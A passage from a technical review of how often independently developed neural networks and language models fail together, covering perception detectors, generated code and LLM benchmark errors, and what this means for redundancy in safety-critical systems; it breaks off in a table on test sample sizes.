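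The models repeatedly answered 100 open-ended prompts. For two answers to the same prompt, Tieman and Markou compressed each one alone and then both joined together. The distance between them is

(size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

where every size is measured after compression. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes, and together to 700, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. If they had nothing in common, the joint file would take about 900 bytes and the distance would be 1. Two identical answers would have a distance near 0.

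This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer and calculated the distances again. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys their order. They then used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones across all 703 pairs of models. A pair's score is the average difference between its real and predicted distances, so a positive score means the models' texts differ more than expected from their length and characters. Two pairs with almost the same raw distance, 0.675 and 0.678, received scores of −0.047 and 0.013.

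A further test checked whether the score predicted errors on ten separate benchmarks. For each pair of models, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, corrected for chance. Among models with similar accuracy whose answers were similar in meaning, pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

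This is good evidence of a relationship, because the prompts and the benchmarks were different, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in rank that remains after allowing for accuracy and meaning. The correlation roughly halved when Tieman and Markou measured meaning with a stronger method, and it weakened with some other compression programs. The raw distance, without the correction for shuffling, was weakly associated with more shared errors.

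The score still had some practical value. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for high diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The number of questions that all five models got wrong was only 0.39 per 100 lower, so the benefit was much smaller for a system that fails only when every version fails.

Tieman and Markou think the relationship is modest partly because the models they measured were not very diverse. The models came from 20 providers, yet their answers to the same prompts were close in meaning. They suggest that this similarity comes from similar training data, architectures and development methods, and perhaps from training one model on another's outputs. They argue that a larger number of truly different models is needed. A wider range might strengthen the relationship, but that remains untested.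 The method also needs long outputs, so it does not apply directly to a detector that reports only boxes and labels.

### Programs that look different and fail together

The July 2026 study *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* compares a substitute measure with counted failures for the same programs. Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues asked 12 language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests.

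CodeBLEU measured how differently the programs were written by comparing their text, grammatical structure and flow of data. The measure of shared failures was the difference, in standard deviations, between the number of tests that both programs failed and the number expected if they failed independently. This averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on extreme cases, such as the largest permitted input.

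Programs by different models were less alike than programs by the same model, and their failures overlapped less. But the two measures ranked the programming languages differently. Python programs looked the most varied, with an average similarity of 0.41 compared with 0.58 for C++, yet pairs of Python programs had the most strongly correlated failures of any language.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. They counted a program or a voting group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test, and defined redundancy effectiveness as

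(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means it did not help. On average, single programs were reliable on 88 percent of problems and groups of three on 90 percent. The effectiveness of groups of three was 0.43, so independent failures would have raised their reliability to roughly 93 percent. The effectiveness of groups of five was only slightly higher, at 0.44.

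The results also show why a checklist should not give every difference the same weight.

| What the three programs have in common | Effectiveness if it is the same | Effectiveness if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped far more than changing the prompt, although a checklist would count each as one difference. The relative benefits may not be the same for other tasks or for stronger models, since the study did not include the largest systems.

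Counting failures can make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which made different programs fail different tests. Programs that rarely failed together in the original tests could therefore fail together on new inputs.

### What a substitute would have to show

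To validate a substitute measure convincingly, engineers would need many pairs of networks that fail often enough for them to count joint failures accurately. The measure would have to predict how often the second network fails when the first has failed, not just how often the two agree or how accurate they are on average. It would also have to do so more accurately than an estimate based only on each network's own error rate, which is easier to measure.

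The test should include only networks that were not used to develop the measure. Leaving out a few pairs is not enough, because each network belongs to many pairs. For instance, each of the 38 language models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so Tieman and Markou calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole models.

A safety calculation also needs a limit rather than a ranking. Suppose 100 pairs of detectors have a certain score, and in 95 of those pairs the second detector misses at most 20 percent of the pedestrians that the first one misses. For a new pair from the same population, an engineer could use 20 percent as an upper limit with roughly 95 percent confidence. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the limit on joint misses is 200 per million. This is far above the one per million expected if the detectors failed independently, but it would be usable. No substitute discussed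 here yet provides such a limit.

The limit might stop being valid if developers trained networks to improve the score. Wald and colleagues changed internal similarity far more than they changed shared errors, so a score calibrated on ordinary networks would have been misleading for theirs. Developers would have to repeat the validation on networks trained to improve the score.

The hardest step is extending the result to networks that almost never fail. Engineers could calibrate a substitute measure on early versions of a detector, which make enough errors to count, and apply it to the finished version. They would then have to show that the relationship between the measure and shared failures stays the same as the detector improves. Conventional software gives a reason for caution, because the advantage of voting moved in opposite directions in the Knight–Leveson and NASA-led experiments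 as programs became more reliable.

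## Which differences in training, design and sensors separate the errors of perception networks?

In the widest experiment so far, the errors of two image classifiers overlapped most when the classifiers differed only in random seed, and least when they were trained on independently collected images. Even the pair with the least overlap shared about half of its errors. Using different sensors might reduce the overlap further, but most of the evidence for this comes from outside perception.

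To compare sources of diversity, an engineer needs to know how often the second network fails when the first fails. Few studies publish this figure, but it can be calculated from the two error rates and the share of images on which exactly one network is right. If the first network errs on 20 percent of images, the second errs on 24 percent, and exactly one is right on 10 percent, then both are wrong on (20 + 24 − 10)/2, or 17 percent. The second network therefore fails on 17/20, or 85 percent, of the images the first gets wrong.

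Most of the networks in these studies date from 2021 or earlier and classify ordinary photographs. The ranking of the results is more likely to hold for today's pedestrian detectors than the percentages are.

### A new random seed

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different random starting weights ended in separate regions of low training error and gave clearly different predictions. Snapshots from a single training run gave much more similar predictions, as did variants made by slightly changing the weights of a finished network. Such variants take little compute to produce, but they are poor substitutes for separately trained networks.

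Fort and colleagues measured how often the networks' predictions differed, not how often the networks were wrong together. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats their explanation and notes that engineers commonly use five networks because each additional one adds less than the one before.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, and recorded every prediction on the 10,000 test images. These data make it possible to estimate shared errors, and they give a far more precise estimate of the difficulty function than anything available for conventional software. One image was misclassified by 64 percent of the networks and another by 39 percent. Whether a particular network classifies such an image correctly depends largely on chance, so adding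 a second network trained with a different seed can help.

The average network erred on 5.58 percent of images. If a new network errs on an image with probability θ, two new networks both err on it with probability θ², and only the first errs with probability θ(1 − θ). Jordan used the error rates of individual images to predict that accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, which implies that θ(1 − θ) averages 2.1 percent over the test set. Two networks therefore both err on about 3.5 percent of images (5.6 − 2.1), compared with 0.31 percent if their errors were independent. When one network errs, the other also errs 62 percent of the time.

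Jordan describes a network's errors on different images as approximately independent. Once the difficulty of each image is known, an error on one image is almost no help in predicting an error on another. Seeds that look good on a test set are therefore mostly lucky. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. For the same reason, an engineer who trains many seeds and picks the pair with the fewest shared errors should expect little or no advantage on new images.

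Another of Jordan's results implies a simple rule for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose that, among images that 30 percent of the networks label "pedestrian", 30 percent really contain one, and that the same match holds at every other percentage. Jordan calls this property class-wise calibration. For images that a share q of the networks label "pedestrian",

P(one network is wrong) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

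P(both networks are wrong) = q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

If misses and false alarms are counted together, two networks from the same recipe therefore share half of their errors, however accurate they are. If each network errs on one image in 1,000, both err on one in 2,000. Both would err on only one in a million if their errors were independent.

Jordan derived a formula from the same property for how much accuracy varies between runs, and tested it on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. The formula accounted for 99.6 percent of the differences between tasks. This strongly supports the rule on ordinary test images, but the error rates were far higher than a braking system could accept. Rare errors could overlap more or less than this average.

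### Splitting one training set

Giving each network its own share of the training data may separate them more strongly. Hans Doran and Monika Reif tried this in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained a copy of the same network on each and added the outputs. Across three variants of the network, the pairs classified 99.50 to 99.57 percent of test images correctly, compared with 99.51 to 99.61 percent for a single network trained on all the images.

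*No One Representation to Rule Them All* cites earlier work with the same result for deep networks, in which groups of networks trained on subsets of the data were no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. Neither result includes a count of shared errors, so splitting the data could still reduce them. But it cannot fill gaps in the data, such as a lack of pedestrians in wheelchairs.

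### A different architecture

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including most of the well-known architectures of the time. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. The average error rate was 24.4 percent, so both were wrong on about 17 percent of images, and when one failed, the other also failed about 69 percent of the time.

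All 66 classifiers failed on 4.7 percent of the images, which is about a fifth of the average classifier's errors. Some of these images may have wrong or debatable labels. The rest matter most for redundancy, because no combination of the 66 includes a classifier that got them right.

Slightly changing a network's design as well as its random seed may separate errors little more than changing the seed alone. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 networks that an automated search had designed for CIFAR-10. The networks' average accuracy and agreement imply that when one failed, another also failed 61 percent of the time. This rate is almost the same as for Jordan's networks, which all had one design, although the two groups differed in training and accuracy.

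*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of 16 convolutional networks using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but the highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which connect their layers differently and have very different depths. That value is imprecise because it comes from only 160 line drawings.

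The networks' errors were much less like people's than like each other's. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa was 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.33 between one person and another. A human supervisor might therefore catch errors that a second network would repeat, at least on unusual images like these, but a supervisor in a car also has to be paying attention and react in time.

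Doran and Reif's digit tests show that networks with very different architectures can disagree much more often than similar ones. One of their convolutional networks misread 42 of 10,000 digits. A second convolutional network gave the same wrong answer on 24 of those, and a simpler, fully connected network did so on 19. The difference of five images is too small to establish an advantage. But the fully connected network itself misread 160 digits, so a voter that required agreement would have left 158 digits undecided, compared with 30 for the two convolutional networks.

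### A different training objective or pre-training set

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* compares several kinds of change in one experiment. Its 2021 tests paired a standard ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, with networks of similar accuracy (74 to 78 percent), so that differences in error overlap would not just reflect differences in accuracy. The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracies.

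| Second network | What differs | Exactly one is right | Both are wrong | Second fails when ResNet-50 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 19.4% | 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 73% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 75% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 16.9% | 15.5% | 66% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Objective and data | 21.4% | 12.8% | 54% |
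| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 23.0% | 12.5% | 53% |

If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 6 percent of images.

SimCLR learns to recognise altered copies of the same image before it trains on labels. Changing the objective in this way separated errors no better than changing the architecture. CLIP and ALIGN, which were trained on other image collections to match images with text, shared fewer errors with ResNet-50. Their architectures also differ from ResNet-50's, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

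More data from a similar source did not have the same effect. ViT-S/16 was pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, but it failed on 71 percent of ResNet-50's errors, about the same share as ViT-B/16, which was trained only on the standard set.

The two networks with the least overlap were also the only ones in the table that never trained on ImageNet's labels. They were "zero-shot", meaning that they classified each image by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. CLIP-S had a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, and its errors overlapped more. Training on the same labels may lead networks to make more of the same mistakes, but CLIP-S is also smaller than CLIP-L, so size could explain the difference instead.

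Part of the benefit came from specialisation. CLIP-S was better at recognising human-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better at plants, animals and other natural subjects. The benefit of such a pair therefore depends on the operating profile. Two networks that complement each other well across all of ImageNet might do so much less on city streets, where one could be better at nearly everything.

The results also look worse when one network is much more accurate than the other. Meta Pseudo Labels, a network trained with 300 million additional images, classified 90.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Exactly one of this network and ResNet-50 was right on 17.4 percent of images, slightly more than for CLIP-S, so the pair looks diverse by that measure. But ResNet-50 was the one that was wrong on most of those images, and the figures imply that it also failed on about 80 percent of the images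 that the better network got wrong. An ordinary detector used as a backup for a very good one may therefore not catch most of its mistakes, even if the two were trained differently.

### Tests on trains and simulated cars

*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), from HTW Berlin, tests three architectures that mark the track ahead of a train in camera images. The networks shared their training data and camera, so only their design and training settings differed. The study scored each network by how closely the marked area matched the true track, and tried two ways of combining the networks on 2,328 test images.

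The first method used the most confident network's output. It picked the best of the three outputs on 57 percent of images and the worst on just over 10 percent. It almost never picked the smallest network, so in practice the system had two versions instead of three. In one tunnel image, it chose a network that was fully confident but had detected no track, although the other two had detected parts of it.

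The second method took a majority vote on each pixel. The vote beat the best single network on 32 percent of images and was worse than the worst network on only 13 images, each time by a tiny margin. Voting worked well when the networks made mistakes in different places. In one image, all three networks marked extra track to the left of the real track, but in different positions, so the vote removed it.

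The article does not count shared failures. Each network was confidently wrong on only 5 to 10 images, but a count could still have been informative. If two networks each had 10 such images and failed independently, they would share an average of 0.04 images, so even one shared image would have been evidence of dependence. The test images were mostly simple, and all came from one Norwegian railway line that had also supplied training images.

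In 2024, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, measured collisions instead of image scores. They put three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector into a simulated car that followed another vehicle, and randomly changed the weights of some detectors to imitate a memory fault or an attack. The table adds up the results of their runs, ten for each combination of detectors.

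| System | No version corrupted | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0 of 30 runs ended in a collision | 27 of 30 | – | – |
| Two versions, both must agree | 0 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 9 of 10 | – |
| Two of three | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 10 |

The three-version system tolerated one corrupted detector in every run. In the two-version system, the voter gave no output when the detectors disagreed, so the car did not update its speed and often ran into the vehicle ahead.

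These runs are evidence for redundancy but provide little evidence about diversity. With three identical copies of one detector, the two intact copies could also have outvoted a corrupted one. The detectors came from one family and received the same images, and none of them caused a collision without corruption. The scenario therefore could not show whether the three sizes share serious learned mistakes.

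### Different sensors

A camera records light from the surroundings, whereas lidar and radar send out their own signals and measure what comes back. Two networks that use different sensors can therefore avoid some causes of joint failure that no change of training would remove, but they can still fail together for other reasons.

| Cause of a missed pedestrian | Does adding lidar or radar to a camera help? |
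|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | Yes, because neither depends on daylight |
| Dense fog | Radar helps more, because fog scatters laser light as well as visible light |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian | Little, if the sensors share a viewpoint |
| The training data contain no such scene | No, if the same drives supplied the data for both networks |
| The labelling rule leaves some people out | No, if both training sets follow the rule |

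The last cause is especially hard to notice. Suppose annotators draw boxes around pedestrians in camera images, and software transfers the boxes to lidar recordings made at the same moment. If the annotation rule leaves out people who are climbing out of a car, the camera and lidar networks both learn to ignore them. The test set probably follows the same rule, so it does not count these joint misses as errors, and the measured joint failure probability is too low.

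Scenes missing from both training sets can cause most of the errors that two networks share, even when the networks use different sensors, just as they can for networks built the same way. Suppose a camera network and a radar network each miss 1,000 pedestrians per million. If they both miss the same 100 in such scenes and their other misses are independent, both networks will miss about 101 of the same pedestrians per million. If all their misses were independent, that number would be about one.

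Sharkey and Sharkey's diesel engine study still has the clearest measurements of shared errors across sensors. Networks given different kinds of sensor data made mostly uncorrelated errors. An engine has a limited set of faults, which the researchers could simulate, so their training data were less likely to have gaps than recordings of city traffic.

Adding more sensors of the same type can help too, as extra cameras did in Nagao and Machida's simulated town, but they would all fail to detect a pedestrian in darkness.

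To measure the benefit for a car, engineers would need simultaneous recordings from both sensors and labels that depend on neither. For example, pedestrians on a test track could carry satellite positioning devices. The engineers could then count the people both networks missed, including any an annotator would have overlooked.

### A partial ranking

For image classifiers of similar accuracy, the 2021 comparison supports a three-level ranking of how much different changes separate errors. Changing only the random seed separates them least. Changing the architecture or the objective separates them somewhat more, but the two are too close to rank. Changing both and training on independently collected data separates them most. This ranking describes typical pairs, and a particular pair may not follow it, as the mixed results for SSD and YOLO detectors showed.

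Splitting one training set can't be ranked here, because the experiments measured only accuracy. There is good reason to rank different sensors first, given their physics and the engine results, but confirming this would require a comparable figure for road scenes. Engineers can also combine several of these changes. A camera network and a lidar network trained on data from different drives, with separately written labelling rules, would avoid more of the known shared causes of error than different sensors alone.

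## How often do large language models make the same mistakes?

Large language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies developed them. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

Many strong models from different companies answer the same public test questions, so researchers can count shared errors across hundreds of models. Perception research rarely reaches that scale with separately developed networks. However, the evidence comes from question answering and forecasting, and none of these studies tested a certified control function. The models also get from a tenth to more than half of the questions wrong. The results therefore provide some evidence of how much separate development reduces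 shared errors, but the percentages do not apply to pedestrian detectors.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Same answer by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
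| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Chance agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Every pair of models agreed more often than chance on HuggingFace, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

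More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average. A shared company adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7, and a shared base architecture adds 8.

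These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often both models are wrong. The chance rates assume that a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Suppose two models that don't know an answer choose independently among the three wrong options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, perhaps because they prefer certain answer letters. They would match 46 percent of the time without sharing any misconception.

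*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that keeps each model's distribution of wrong answers. However, it covers only 46 science questions. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both answered the same 12 questions incorrectly, too few for a statistically significant result. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. But this pattern depended on one small model, so it probably does not explain agreement across hundreds of models.

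### A score that corrects for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity score that allows for the models' accuracy and also checks whether their wrong answers match. It uses the same formula as kappa, with new definitions of the two terms. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. If their accuracies are a1 and a2 and every question has m options, then

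chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model is right on 80, both are right on 70, and both are wrong on 10. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3 percent. The score depends on how often the models gave the same wrong answer on the 10 questions both missed.

| | Same wrong answer on 8 | Same wrong answer on none |
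|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 78% | 70% |
| Kappa for right and wrong | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Score of Goel and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Kappa cannot distinguish between the two cases. The new score is still positive in the second case because the models fail together on 10 questions, compared with the 4 expected if their failures were independent.

The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If one model assigns two options 49 and 51 percent and another assigns them 51 and 49, their top answers differ, but the full version counts this as about 50 percent agreement, the probability that answers drawn at random from the two models would match.

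An engineer who knows the score and both models' accuracies can work out only a range for the number of joint failures. In the first case, the number of questions both models get wrong and the number on which they give the same wrong answer must add up to 18. The second number cannot exceed the first, so the models fail together on between 9 and 18 questions.

### Forecasts and estimates

Numerical answers let researchers compare the size and direction of errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro already knew the outcomes and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but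 removing 154 suspicious questions barely changed the average correlation.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and two forecasters pick random probabilities with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both errors are positive when the outcome is no and negative when it is yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though the forecasts are independent.

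All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model, so surprising outcomes alone do not explain the models' errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 has an error of −2. They averaged each model's errors over about 350 answers to each question. Across the 105 pairs of models, these average errors had a mean correlation of 0.83.

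Extreme quantities inflated this figure, because every model's estimates tended towards about a million. Measures that limit the influence of extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67, and removing this tendency gave 0.60 to 0.69. The models therefore shared more than a tendency to avoid extreme answers.

Combining 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 percent, whereas answers with independent and unbiased errors would have reduced it by at least 74 percent. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6 percent lower than teams built from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. The study did not include the largest models or models in a reasoning mode.

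### What shared errors cost a vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
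| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The majority vote was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model, but an engineer who knew which model was best would have got more accurate answers by using it alone. If 15 models with this average accuracy had failed independently, their majority would have been right on about 98 percent of questions. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

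Guessing could produce the figure in the last row, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as showing that the group "knows" nearly every answer. If 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of questions. The last row gives the maximum accuracy of any rule that selects one of the models' answers, and much of the gap between actual accuracy and that maximum may be impossible to close.

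Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. For k models with mean correlation r,

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

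The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it does not directly give the probability that every model fails. In this case, its result agrees fairly well with the observed failures. Each model was wrong on about 32 percent of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Two independent models with that error rate would both fail on about 105 items, and three would all fail on about 34, so the nine models failed together about as often as two or three independent ones.

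### Does a different model family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families makes them less likely to accept the same false claim. They used 15 models from five families and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their failures from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

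The formula for joint failure shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, both accept 9.8 percent at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2 percent at a correlation of 0.26. Using a slightly less accurate second model can cancel that gain. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an engineer would learn far more by measuring a pair than by checking which companies made the models.

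Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They paired opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one in each pair was true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, the test cannot detect the shared error. The method therefore gives a lower limit on joint failures, while a safety calculation needs an upper limit.

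### Why do the models share errors?

Shared training text is a plausible cause, since developers all draw on the public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares four models' mistakes about the world's writing systems. The models did well on different scripts but got the same features wrong, and their patterns of false positives had an average correlation of 0.91. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases, but compared only five subject areas. Both results are consistent with models learning misconceptions from human writing, but neither study tested this by changing the training text.

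Models can also learn mistakes from each other's outputs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. One may have learned from the other, or both may have had a common source, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

In the law test, models tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they chose a specific and plausible option instead. Such attractive wrong options help explain why failing models gave the same answer, but models still fail together when the options are removed. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), at least one model was right on each of 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, but all of the models failed on 10 of those questions when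 they had to write their own answers. Without options, a model that does not know the answer can no longer get it right by a lucky guess.

Kohli tested whether difficult items explained the errors and found that they accounted for only 7 to 14 percent of the vote's shortfall on the main dataset. This result does not contradict the Eckhardt–Lee model, which defines an item's difficulty as the probability that a version fails on it. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about an item, and an item that is easy for people can still be difficult for language models.

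Errors in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Manrique and colleagues found one faulty question among their ten hardest, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others among the ten depended on a document the models did not have or a ruling from after their training. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as possible key errors, but removing these changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent, so faulty keys were not the main cause of shared error in that study.

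### Evidence that errors are partly separate

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. The correlation between two models' results, with each answer marked right or wrong, ranged from 0.38 to 0.65 depending on the pair. Herambourg and colleagues conclude that the models partly complement each other. Most of the researchers work for the company whose calculators supplied the correct answers.

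About two-thirds of the mistakes were arithmetic slips or rounding errors. Two models that use the same correct method can slip at different steps, so these errors would be less likely to coincide than errors from a shared misconception. But the marking was strict, and one model failed a question for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9.

Even the two models with the lowest correlation, about 0.38, shared many failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 37 percent of tasks and ChatGPT-5 on 50.6 percent. From these figures, the formula for joint failure implies that ChatGPT-5 also failed on about 75 percent of the tasks that Gemini got wrong. ORCA's correlations are similar to those in Kohli's study and cannot be compared directly with the 0.77 and 0.83 for numerical errors. They are good evidence that the models are not copies of one another, but they do not show that the models fail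 independently.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of questions, consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty did not explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it.

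Faulty answer keys could explain some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 1 percent of questions, and two models otherwise err independently. If each model really errs on 20 percent of questions, the second will be marked wrong on about 24 percent of the questions the first is marked wrong on. If each errs on only 2 percent, that figure will be about 35 percent. The models would seem to become more alike as they improve, because questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

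Raw agreement can also overstate how often models make the same mistakes. In the law test, the strongest models formed a tight cluster regardless of which company made them, but this is weak evidence of shared mistakes because highly accurate models must agree often. The best two were right on 90.5 and 86.9 percent of questions, so they had to agree on at least 77 percent. For the two weakest, the minimum was only 16 percent.

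Chen's June 2026 study covers some of the newest models whose errors have been counted, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that errors still overlap across 67 models from 21 providers, though it does not isolate the effect of capability. The overlap depends heavily on the task, with a mean correlation of 0.53 in mathematics, 0.27 in programming and 0.25 in multiple-choice science. Two other studies of programming, one with 12 language models and one with coding agents, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the failures were independent.

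Combining different models still helped when they were about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three models of similar accuracy. The group of different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen also formed every possible group of three from 15 models of varying quality. On average, the majority vote in these groups was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier one.

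A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation also underestimated how often all 67 language models would fail on the same problem. It predicted that this would happen on 2.3 percent of 330 mathematics problems, but it happened on 5.2 percent. Chen attributes the excess to a small set of problems that none of the language models can solve, which pairwise correlations cannot reveal. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems, and the automatic marking is sensitive to how a model writes its answer. Even if the marking was correct, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

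## How much testing would show that two networks rarely fail together?

To show with 99 percent confidence that two networks fail together on fewer than one input in a million, an engineer needs to test them on about 4.6 million representative inputs without a joint failure. Showing that a single network fails that rarely takes just as many inputs. Language models fail so often that researchers can count their shared errors on a few hundred questions, but two good pedestrian detectors might make no shared errors in a large test set.

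### The rule for a test without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each input, and the test inputs are separate random draws from the operating profile. The system passes n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, it would pass 4,603 inputs in a row only 1 percent of the time. An engineer who sees 4,603 passes can therefore rule out, with 99 percent confidence, any failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. For small p, the number of inputs is roughly

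n = −ln(1 − confidence)/p

| Claim about the failure probability | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
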